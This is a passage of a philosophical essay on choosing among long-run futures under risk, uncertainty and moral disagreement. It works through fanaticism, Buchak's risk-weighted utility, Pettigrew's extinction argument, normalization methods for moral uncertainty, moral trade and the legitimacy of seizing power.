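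Moorhouse and MacAskill give a pair of options where the sacrifice would be larger. The safer option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and no chance of dystopia. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. In both cases the remaining probability goes to extinction. On a linear view that values a near-best future at 1, Common-sense utopia at 0.0001, extinction at 0 and dystopia at −1, the ambitious option is worth about 0.60 and the safer one about 0.05. Any limit on the chance of dystopia below 10% would rule out the ambitious option. If dystopia is instead valued at −k and the other values stay the same, ruling out that option is right only if k is above about 6.5.

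The limit also needs a rule for when no policy meets it. If the maximum were 0.1%, all three policies would fail and only guaranteed extinction would pass. A sensible fallback is to choose whichever of the three policies has the lowest chance of a hellish future, which is A. Because the limit applies equally to a hell around one star and a hell around every star, anyone who uses it should set a much stricter limit for the largest hells.

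## Choosing an attitude to risk and unknown probabilities

Some people would accept a lower expected value in return for a safer prospect. Calculating an expected value also requires probabilities, which nobody can estimate for the far future with much confidence.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose policy B also had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a future a billion times as valuable as the best feasible one. That would raise B's expected value by 1, from 0.32 to 1.32, and put B far ahead of C almost regardless of the rest of the forecast.

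*Fanaticism* is the view that such trades are worth making for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, provided the prize is large enough. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* describes a case called Dyson's Wager. A donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research on positronium that has a minuscule chance of leading to astronomically many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value if the number of lives is large enough.

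Most people would give the money to the malaria charity, but it is hard to find a general rule that agrees with them. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* begins with God offering a ticket to someone on their deathbed. Suppose the ticket guarantees one more happy year. The person can trade it for a ticket that promises ten times as many years and is 99.9% as likely to work, and can repeat the trade. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has only about a 2 × 10⁻²² chance of working, so the person will almost certainly die at once.

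Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A *timid* theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before, without the last being better than the first.

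Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit, but setting a limit makes it timid, because near the limit no prize can justify a slightly higher risk.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is the most acceptable of these. He says an opponent of fanaticism must refuse some attractive trades, and must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. For example, someone who ignores all chances below one in a billion may stake a great deal on a chance just above that threshold and nothing on one just below it. The opponent's ranking must also depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. Limiting the total value of the universe has the same consequence. The opponent must also sometimes refuse a gamble that they know they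 would accept if they learned more, whatever they learned. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the Egypt argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

These drawbacks are serious, but they don't force anyone to be a fanatic. In his reply to the deathbed case, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. That is reasonable advice about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, but it leaves open how large values must be before the theory breaks down. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a more structured compromise by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which preferences are incomplete and a person may be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

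A practical first step is to check whether a choice depends on tiny probabilities. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, proposes cutting the same amount of probability from the best and worst ends of each prospect, then recalculating. The smaller the cut that changes the choice, the more the choice depends on extremes. In the version of the example with the extra possibility, cutting just over a billionth from each end moves B from first place back to second. In the original example, C stays first however much we cut, even when only the medians are left (0.1 for A and B, 0.6 for C).

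### When there is no average

An expected value may not even exist. Decision theorists illustrate this with the *Pasadena game*, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on for ever. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If we add the terms in this order, their sum approaches about 0.69. If we instead take two negative terms after each positive one, the sum approaches about 0.35. Other orders give any total we like, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

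In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may have this problem. He considers a time so distant that we have almost no evidence about the specifics of what comes after it. If life survives until then, it may exist in many clusters that the expansion of space has cut off from each other. Each cluster can die out or found new ones. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the total number of years that clusters exist can be enormous, and those years may be good or bad on average.

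Wilkinson approximates the result with a distribution he calls the *Aquila game*. For very large values v, the probability density shrinks in proportion to 1/v^1.5. This is fast enough for the probabilities to add up to 1, but too slow for the game to have an expected value. Although every outcome is finite, the good outcomes together contribute infinity to the calculation and the bad ones contribute minus infinity. Mixing even a small chance of this game into any ordinary forecast leaves the whole forecast without an expected value.

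Expected value, strictly applied, then can't rank any two actions. We can't use it to conclude that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two kinds of breakfast cereal are equally good. Wilkinson considers this absurd and looks for ways to avoid it.

One option is to shrink extreme values before averaging, which amounts to a particular attitude to risk. He suggests using the square root of the value. For this game the average of the square roots still narrowly fails to exist, but the average of the cube roots does exist.

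Wilkinson prefers to keep a neutral attitude to risk and extend expected value instead. One existing extension compares two prospects percentile by percentile, for example median against median. It correctly ranks saving the child above doing nothing, but it gives no answer when an action changes the chance of extinction. Wilkinson develops another percentile-based approach that he thinks can handle such cases.

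His argument requires only a non-zero chance that isolated clusters could keep multiplying, which is hard to rule out. But a comparison that depends entirely on that chance is already fanatical, so people who give little weight to tiny chances have a reason to ignore it. Policies A, B and C avoid this problem only because the example has five classes with fixed values.

### Paying for a safer prospect

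A person can be cautious about ordinary risks too. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from each new species. At one reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value by one species, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this. Start with the value of the worst outcome. Then go up through the better outcomes, and multiply each improvement by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. Expected value uses the chance p itself as the weight. A cautious person uses something smaller, such as p². For policy A, with steps from −1 to 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1, this gives:

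−1 + (1 × 0.995²) + (0.1 × 0.90²) + (0.5 × 0.20²) + (0.4 × 0.05²) = 0.092

The same calculation gives 0.057 for B and 0.208 for C, so B drops below A. The table shows what happens as the exponent rises. The second column gives the guaranteed number of species that Sheila would consider exactly as good as an even chance of 100.

| Weight | Guaranteed species | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
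|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50 | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 | C |
| p² | 25 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.208 | C |
| p³ | 12.5 | 0.062 | −0.070 | 0.101 | C |
| p⁴ | 6.25 | 0.047 | −0.147 | 0.028 | A |

A ranks above B once the exponent reaches about 1.7, a degree of caution many people would accept. A ranks above C only once the exponent reaches about 3.6, where Sheila would choose eight or nine species for certain over a 50% chance of 100. In this example, ordinary caution is therefore a good reason to reject B but a poor reason to reject C.

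The usual objection to Buchak's theory is that being cautious in each choice can lead to a worse overall result. Suppose Sheila must also choose between a third reserve with 49 guaranteed species and a fourth with 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't, the reverse of the second reserve. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98 species, but choosing both gambles would guarantee her 100. Pettigrew answers that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she can see that the risks cancel out and choose both gambles. If she doesn't know, her mistake is no stranger than the ones people make when new evidence changes their minds. For long-run policy, this is a reason to judge a whole portfolio, because two risky projects that succeed in opposite circumstances may be safe together.

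### Does caution favour extinction?

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to construct a disturbing argument. He considers four futures, measured in years of extraordinarily good human life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest |
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |

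A donor can support a fund that works for a long happy future or one that works for a peaceful end to humanity. The first lowers the probability of extinction by six in ten billion and raises that of the happy future by three in ten billion, the middling future by two and the miserable future by one. The second raises the probability of extinction by six in ten billion and lowers that of each other outcome by two. Supporting the first fund has the higher expected value. But Pettigrew finds that if the weight is p raised to any power above 1.5, the donor should support the second fund, and that even doing nothing is better than supporting the first.

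This happens because p² gives a one-in-a-million chance of the best future a weight of one in a trillion, but gives a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst future a weight of about two in a billion. The worst future therefore gets about 2,000 times the weight of the best one, even though the best one is a thousand times as likely.

The conclusion also depends on how the second fund is assumed to work. Taking two units of probability from each future cuts the chance of the miserable one by a fifth but the chance of the happy one by only 0.02%. It seems more natural to assume that hastening extinction would reduce the chances of all the other futures by the same proportion. With that change and a weight of p², supporting the second fund is worse than doing nothing, because making middling futures less likely does far more harm than making miserable ones less likely does good. Even on Pettigrew's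 original figures, certain extinction scores only 10⁶, while doing nothing scores about 10¹³. So the argument shows less about risk aversion than about the effects of a fund that is unusually good at preventing misery.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) raise the practical objection that working directly against miserable futures is probably a better way to prevent them than hastening extinction, which could make them more likely. Anyone who thinks survival is bad on balance faces the same objection.

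Pettigrew has a second argument, meant to cover people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines a climber who leads a roped group of eight and has to decide whether to go on. Five would accept the danger and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because people who make risky choices for others should give extra weight to the cautious. Future populations will probably include many cautious people, so he concludes that we should be cautious on their behalf.

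Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the climber may simply have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also show that the idea fails when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life is certain to be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude implies that she should have had the other. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, makes the related objection that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it can vary.

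These replies seem strong enough to defeat the second argument. They don't show that caution itself is mistaken, and Buchak draws a milder conclusion from caution. According to Pettigrew, she argued in a 2019 lecture that preventing extinction should come before improving people's health today, which should come before raising the chance of a wonderful long-run future. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction. In the published version of his paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he says he is agnostic about what to conclude.

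### How quickly influence fades

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. In practice, we know little about the distant effects of our actions, and Tarsney asks whether anything we do now can still make a predictable difference after thousands of years. He thinks the obstacle is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the exact probability of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders and include enough correct predictions and new theorems to persuade them to follow it.

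Tarsney's model compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. To estimate the increase, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those 1,000 years, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. The money buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available, or two trillionths, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this estimate far too pessimistic, and chooses it to make the case for longtermism harder to establish.

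Later events can cancel the difference the money made. A catastrophe could still destroy the civilisation the money helped to save. If the money wasn't spent and humanity died out, another species or an alien civilisation could take humanity's place. If such events happen at an average rate r per year, the chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt).

If civilisation stays on Earth at its present size, the expected benefit of reducing existential risk is roughly civilisation's yearly value multiplied by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and divided by r, the yearly rate of cancelling events. In units of 10,000 healthy years, civilisation produces 600,000 units a year, so the benefit is about 0.000000012/r. Public health is worth 1 unit, so reducing existential risk is better only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one cancelling event every 83 million years.

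If civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. With 300 million people per star, the break-even rate rises to 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. At one event every 100,000 years, reducing existential risk would be over 30,000 times as valuable as public health, with nearly all the benefit coming in the first million years or so.

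Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. He gives space settlement a probability of one in 1,000. If it happens, he gives a probability of one in 1,000 to r being one event per million years or less. These assumptions alone make reducing existential risk worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Adding small chances of faster travel and of stars supporting vastly more minds raises the figure to about 160 billion times.

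These results support longtermism for people who maximise expected value, but they again raise the problem of fanaticism. Tarsney says that most of the benefit could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic estimates, reversing the choice would require ignoring probabilities as high as 10⁻⁸, or even higher. So people who agree on the whole model can still disagree about whether to act on it.

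The model also gives a reason to prefer changes that are hard to undo. Tarsney suspects that improvements to institutions or values are easier to reverse, or to make later, than the prevention of extinction. If so, r is higher for these improvements, which counts against trying to improve futures in which humanity survives, unless lock-in is likely.

### Being clueless

Tarsney assumes that a reasonable person has an exact probability for everything that matters. Many philosophers doubt this. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of *cluelessness*. The simple kind applies to acts like helping the pedestrian across the road, where we have no more reason to expect good distant effects than bad ones and can treat the two as cancelling out. In the complex kind, we have reasons on both sides and can't tell how they balance. For example, a new world institution might prevent wars but also make tyranny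 easier. It seems arbitrary to say either that these effects exactly cancel or that one outweighs the other by some exact amount.

One response is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges such as 10% to 25%. Mogensen argues that if our uncertainty about long-run effects is deep enough, the ranges can be so wide that we can't rank a very effective charity above an ordinary one.

*Unawareness* makes this worse, because a forecast can include only possibilities that someone has thought of. Tarsney notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that such unawareness undermines attempts to rank actions by all their consequences.

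How much unawareness matters depends on whether the unimagined futures differ between policies. Suppose we reserve 20% of the probability for them under every policy and shrink the existing forecasts to fit. The known part of C is then worth 0.32 and the known part of A 0.164, a lead of 0.156. C keeps its lead unless the unimagined futures are, on average, more than 0.78 worse under C than under A, which is most of the distance from extinction to the best feasible future. If we reserve 60% instead, a difference of more than 0.13 reverses the ranking. So we can still compare some policies despite unawareness, but a small lead in a speculative forecast is very weak evidence that one policy is better.

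### Rules for ranges

Suppose the probabilities for A are known but those for the other policies are not. B's chance of a near-best future is somewhere between 10% and 25%, and whatever it falls short of 25% goes to empty futures. C's chance of a mostly great future is between 10% and 50%, and whatever it falls short of 50% goes to mediocre futures. If the two chances can vary separately, the extreme cases are:

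| Case | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B low, C low | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.20 | A |
| B low, C high | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.40 | C |
| B high, C low | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.20 | B |
| B high, C high | 0.205 | 0.32 | 0.40 | C |

The simplest approach is to pick one probability from each range and carry on as before. The midpoints give B 0.245 and C 0.30, so C comes first. This always produces a ranking, but someone who needs a range has no good reason to use its midpoint.

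**Best worst case.** *Maximin* for ranges means choosing the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. (Bostrom's objection to maximin concerned the worst outcome, which is extinction or worse under every policy.) The lowest values are 0.205 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.20 for C, so A wins. This rule makes sense for people who want a guarantee and can't correct a mistake later. Here, though, choosing A means giving up a possible gain of 0.195 to avoid a possible loss of 0.005. If C's range started at 12% instead of 10%, its lowest value would be 0.21 and C would win. A also benefits from the assumption that its forecast is exact, whereas a real policy can look safe because nobody has examined what might go wrong.

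**Smallest regret.** A policy's *regret* in each case is how far it falls short of the best policy for that case. The rule is to minimise the largest regret:

- Policy A: 0.195, if C is high
- Policy B: 0.23, if B is low and C is high
- Policy C: 0.12, if B is high and C is low

So C comes first. This rule counts missed opportunities as well as losses, which suits people who care about both ends of the range. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result, so whoever writes the list of options can influence the choice between the others. Suppose we add a policy D, worth 0.45 when C is low and 0 when C is high. D's largest regret is 0.40, which makes it the worst choice by this rule. But adding D raises A's largest regret to 0.245 and C's to 0.25, which puts A first.

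**Maximality.** Under this rule, a policy is permissible unless some other policy has a higher expected value at every probability in the ranges. This is the same test as for people who can't give a mostly great future an exact value. Each of the three policies is best in at least one case, so all three are permissible. Maximality doesn't require more precise probabilities than we have, and unlike regret, it can't make A better than C just because someone adds D. But it rules out few policies when the ranges are wide. It can also permit a series of choices that is certain to make things worse. Someone could swap C for A, then swap A for a version of C that is worth 0.01 less in every case, without making a forbidden choice.

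All these results assume that B's and C's chances vary separately. But the two chances might depend on the same unknown fact, such as how well people cooperate once they are rich, so that they are either both low or both high. Only the first and last rows of the table would then be possible. If the two chances rise in step, C is better than B across the whole range, so maximality rules B out, and C's largest regret falls from 0.12 to 0.005. Finding out what the two chances have in common could therefore settle more than narrowing either range alone.

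## Allowing for disagreement about what is good

More evidence could narrow the range of probabilities for each policy, but forecasting can't settle whether a mediocre future is worth 0.1 or 0.9. People disagree about that value because they disagree about what is good, and many are unsure of their own view.

*Moral uncertainty and public justification* points out that moral uncertainty and moral disagreement have given rise to separate fields of philosophy. Philosophers of moral uncertainty study what one person should do when she can't tell which moral theory is right. Those who work on public reason liberalism, a tradition associated with John Rawls, study how a society can justify its rules to citizens who reason in good faith but reach different conclusions. A standard for everyone's future has to address both problems. Even someone who resolved her own doubts perfectly might have no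 right to decide everyone else's future on that basis. A compromise that satisfied everyone who made it could also be badly wrong, perhaps because it ignored beings who had no part in it.

### One future, many verdicts

Moorhouse and MacAskill list aspects of today's world that are moral catastrophes according to different views. The first two columns below come from their list, and the third applies each complaint to a future that an easygoing liberal could call excellent.

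| View | What it condemns today | A future it might condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Most religions | Most people follow the wrong faith, or none | A happy, secular civilisation |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drugs | A society where everyone lives as they like |
| Environmentalism | Climate change and the loss of species and ecosystems | Industry on every habitable planet |
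| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and alienated workers | A market society with no poverty but vast fortunes |

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that on each of these views today's world has lost much of its potential, but not that it is worse than extinction on any of them. A religious believer could likewise call the secular civilisation a tragedy and still prefer it to an empty planet. The dispute over whether to settle space is sharper, because settlement is a catastrophe on some views and accounts for most of the value at stake on others.

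Further reflection may not end disagreement about what is good. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if there are objective moral facts, they could be so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are no such facts, people who reflect only work out what their own starting attitudes imply, and those attitudes differ from person to person. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including experiences no human has had.

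### Averaging over moral views

One approach treats uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given moral theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The rule is to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, weighting each theory by one's credence in it (the probability one gives to its being right), as in an expected value calculation.

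They give the example of Rebecca, who is evenly divided between two theories of what makes a life go well, one that counts only pleasure and one that counts only self-realisation. She can choose a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a mixed life with almost as much of both as she could have. Neither theory ranks the mixed life first, because the decadent life has slightly more pleasure and the life of study has slightly more self-realisation. The mixed life still seems clearly the right choice for someone in her position.

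To compare prospects, we can average their values in the same way. Suppose someone divides her credence between the original scores in the worked example and the easygoing ones, on which a mediocre future is already worth 0.9. Both sets of scores run from −1 to 1. Policy C beats policy A by 0.195 on the original scores, and A beats C by about 0.0755 on the easygoing ones. If q is her credence in the easygoing view, A comes out ahead when:

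q × 0.0755 > (1 − q) × 0.195

This is true once q passes about 72%. (B is never the best choice, because it loses to C on both sets of scores.) So she could think the easygoing view twice as likely as its rival and still be right to choose C, because she would lose more by wrongly choosing A than by wrongly choosing C.

The result changes if the fussy scores replace the original ones. B then comes first if her credence in the easygoing view is below about 43%, A comes first if it is higher, and C never comes first.

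### Putting the views on one scale

The 72% figure assumes that a value of 1 means the same amount on both views, but nothing in either view guarantees this. Multiplying all of one view's scores by ten would greatly change the average without changing how that view ranks prospects.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider a choice to halve average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. This is wrong if average wellbeing is what matters and right if total wellbeing is. The problem is how to tell whether making the change is a worse mistake on the first view than refusing it is on the second.

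*Beyond Existential Risk* describes five ways to set a common scale:

- **Range:** the views agree on the difference in value between the best and worst possible outcomes.
- **Best-zero:** they agree on the difference between the best outcome and an outcome worth zero.
- **Worst-zero:** they agree on the difference between the worst outcome and an outcome worth zero.
- **Variance:** they agree on how widely values are spread around their average.
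- **Standard value:** they agree on the difference between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and the same world in which someone stubbed a toe today.

The worked example shows how much the choice can matter. The table shows how much credence the easygoing view needs before A beats C. In the last column, a hellish future scores −10 instead of −1 on the easygoing view. The variance figures weight the five classes of future equally, and the standard-value figures assume that the difference in value between extinction and a mediocre future is the same across views.

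| Method | Hellish future at −1 on both views | Hellish future at −10 on the easygoing view |
|---|---|---|
| Best-zero | 72% | 48% |
| Range | 72% | 84% |
| Worst-zero | 72% | 90% |
| Variance | 75% | 86% |
| Standard value | 96% | 89% |

Best-zero favours views on which the worst futures are far worse than the best are good, because it leaves their enormous negative scores intact. Worst-zero has the opposite effect, because it shrinks every score on that view to a tenth of its size, so the −10 becomes −1. Range is a compromise between the two, but it favours views that put nearly every option at one of two extremes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who has 99% credence in a utilitarian view with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. If the limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, range makes a single lie as bad on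 the absolutist view as those lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She then shouldn't lie even to a murderer looking for her family.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that all three methods tie the scale to the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best possible outcome on a linear view therefore looked vastly better than before. Anyone who fixed that outcome at 1 would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in ordinary decisions. It seems absurd for a view to become almost irrelevant because there is more room for what it values.

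Standard value avoids this problem but can let one view dominate. Making the views agree on the value of a mediocre future multiplies the original scores by nine relative to the easygoing ones, so A needs 96% credence in the first column. It multiplies the fussy scores by 900, so B comes first unless credence in the fussy view is below about 0.15%. An even more extreme view holds that nobody should tell a lie to save fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If that view agrees with utilitarianism about the value of a life, a credence of one in a million in it is enough to rule out almost any lie.

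MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer equalizing the variance of theories' scores because they want theories with equal credence to have "equal say". A theory that scores every option the same has no influence on a decision, and its influence grows as its scores move away from uniformity. If we measure that distance in the ordinary geometric way, theories have equal influence when their scores have equal variance. This isn't a proof, because other measures of distance support other methods, including equalizing the range. The variance method also requires a weight for every option someone might face, and nobody can list all those options. One can also object that we owe fairness to people, not theories. Scaling up a theory's scores misrepresents it if little is at stake according to that theory.

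Moorhouse and MacAskill use several methods to compare a safer option with an ambitious one that has a 10% chance of dystopia. They divide credence equally among a view with no limits on value, a view with both upper and lower limits, and a view with only an upper limit. The best feasible future scores 1 on all three views, and the worst scores −1, −1 and −10,000 respectively. If we average these scores directly, the ambitious option is worth about −333 and the safer one about 0.53. If we first normalize the scores by variance, the two options are worth roughly the same, with the safer one slightly ahead.

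They also build a scale by comparing the views in pairs. Bad things seem to be equally bad on the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit, and reaching the upper limit seems to be equally good on the two views that have one. On these assumptions, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unlimited view, and the ambitious option scores about ten times as much as the safer one.

Since there is no agreed method, trying several is a sensible precaution. If both views assign a hellish future a value of −1, someone with 60% credence in the easygoing view should choose C under all five methods. If her credence is 80%, the choice depends on the method, and she should be much less confident in whichever option she chooses.

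### Rules that need no common scale

The simplest alternative is *my favourite theory*, which means acting on whichever theory one finds most likely. Someone with 60% credence in the easygoing view and 40% in the original view would choose A. But suppose she notices that the easygoing view has two slightly different versions and gives each 30%. The original view is now the one she finds most likely, so under this rule she should switch to C, even though she has learned nothing that makes A worse.

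Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories count as the same if someone is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this makes the problem worse, because almost any difference then creates a new theory. They imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but is unsure exactly how much more. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view, so her 2% credence in utilitarianism makes it her favourite theory.

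She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. That solves the counting problem, but it still doesn't account for how wrong each option could be. She would accept a 49% chance of doing something terrible to avoid a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong.

The *moral parliament* is a more appealing idea. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. A small group of delegates can win on the issue they care about most by giving way on others, so the method gives some weight to stakes without needing a common scale. Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea, which he was developing with Ord, and called the metaphor "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version based on *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes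 has a 30% chance of winning.

Different rules for bargaining and voting can still produce different decisions, so one has to defend the rules as well as the credences. Bargaining also helps less when there is only one issue with two options, because the delegates have nothing to trade. A party that considers the choice vital may then have no more influence than an equally large party that hardly cares.

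A policy that everyone ranks in the middle can be a poor compromise. In the worked example, easygoing delegates want A, fussy ones want B, and both rank C in the middle. A lottery with a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of B is better than C on both views. The lottery is worth about 0.749 on the easygoing scores, compared with 0.745 for C, and about 0.101 on the fussy scores, compared with 0.085 for C.

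### Compromise between people

Unlike imaginary delegates, people can lie about what they value. If a government averaged everyone's stated scores, people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every method of combining scores either lets someone benefit from lying, makes one person a dictator, or sometimes picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another.

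Trade relies less on what people say, because they have to give something up. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both sides think the world is better or they have better met their moral obligations. For example, one person might start recycling if another stops littering.

The gains could be much larger in space. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case where most people want something like Common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other reachable galaxy, both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups could also gain by trading if they value different places or differ in how patient they are. They might also share the same resources, as when people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

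A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* thinks a deal may be possible between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who hope for worthy successors with quite different values. Dividing space between them could satisfy both sides if each cares only about its own territory. But people who want most of the cosmos left untouched, or who think suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs, would object to what happens in other people's galaxies. They would have to pay others to hold back, and the others might ask for more than they have. A majority can also ban the goods that a minority values most, which prevents the minority from producing them even with its own resources.

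Trade is least promising between linear views. If two groups want to fill the universe with different things, every galaxy one gains is lost to the other. Shared interests can even make trade harder. For example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

A linear view's share of resources before any trade therefore matters a lot. *Convergence and Compromise* roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about one in 100 of those with linear preferences of any kind. A linear view with a share that small and little to gain from trade would get a future worth only around 0.01.

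Threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. If he agrees, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he may think the world would have been better without her.

Even if people carried out only a few such threats, *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that a mostly great future would be likely only on views that put an upper limit on value, subtract bad things from good ones before applying the limit, and don't give the bad things much extra weight. If people could prevent such threats, a mostly great future would be likely on all but linear views. These conclusions are tentative, since there is very little public research on threats, partly because writing about them might encourage them.

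Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone who holds the best views will be in a position to trade for them. If one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random has only about a 1% chance of including someone who does. Real rulers aren't chosen at random, and people who seek power may be even less likely to hold that view.

The timing of the bargain also matters. Today, many people would be satisfied with ordinary comforts and would accept modest shares of distant galaxies. Once they are rich enough to have those comforts anyway, they may want as many galaxies as they can get, which would make the same agreement much harder to reach.

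### Whether the process has to be legitimate

A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, because under the right conditions the dictator would discover what is good and pursue it. Even if they are right, most people would object to living under a ruler they never accepted, however well that ruler used the galaxies' resources.

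Someone who doubts that people will ever agree might be tempted to seek power herself. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a person who has a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold. By her own standards, this raises the value of the future by about a millionth of what it would be if she controlled everything. If people would broadly agree after reflection, she could do as much good without seizing power, by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. This is a good reason for ordinary people not to seek power, but a weak one for somebody who might soon control a dominant army or AI company. The objection to that person seizing power has to be that it is wrong in itself.

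One way to include this objection is to lower the score of any future reached illegitimately, but the penalty would have to be very large. If policy C required a coup, C would still beat A unless the coup lowered the prospect's value by at least 0.195, or almost a fifth of the value of the best feasible future. Few people would consider a brief injustice at the start of a future lasting billions of years to be that bad, unless the victims' descendants also had no say.

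It seems more natural to treat legitimacy as a limit on what people may do. Someone can then admit that C offers the better prospect and still refuse to take part in the coup. This also fits public reason liberalism, which is about how people may use power over each other rather than which outcomes are best.

A legitimate process can still produce a terrible result for those who have no say in it, even if everyone who takes part agrees. Voters might freely decide to treat digital minds as property, and the minds might have no vote. Humans already kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or strike. People who don't yet exist can't object to decisions about whether they will ever exist.

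## Choosing a nearer target that can be aimed at

A government could settle every question so far, including how to value a mediocre future and how much weight to give a hellish one, and still not know whether to sign a particular treaty, because its officials can't trace the treaty's effects over a million years. They need a nearer target, meaning a state of society that they could recognise once they reached it and that makes a good long-run future more likely.

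### Horizons and basins

The *planning horizon* is roughly how far ahead people can prepare for specific events. It is usually less than twenty years away, though it varies with the subject and the planner. Beyond it, people can prepare in broad ways, for instance by training scientists without knowing what they will have to study. At the *foresight horizon*, even broad preparation mostly stops working, because nobody can predict whether its effects will be good or bad. That horizon might be a thousand years away, or much closer if technology changes faster.

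The exceptions are states that last once a society enters them, and extinction is the clearest example. In dynamical systems theory, a *basin of attraction* is a set of states from which a system always moves towards the same end, as a ball anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Maxipok makes good sense in these terms because, if all other effects fade, people can at least try to be outside the catastrophe basin when they reach the foresight horizon.

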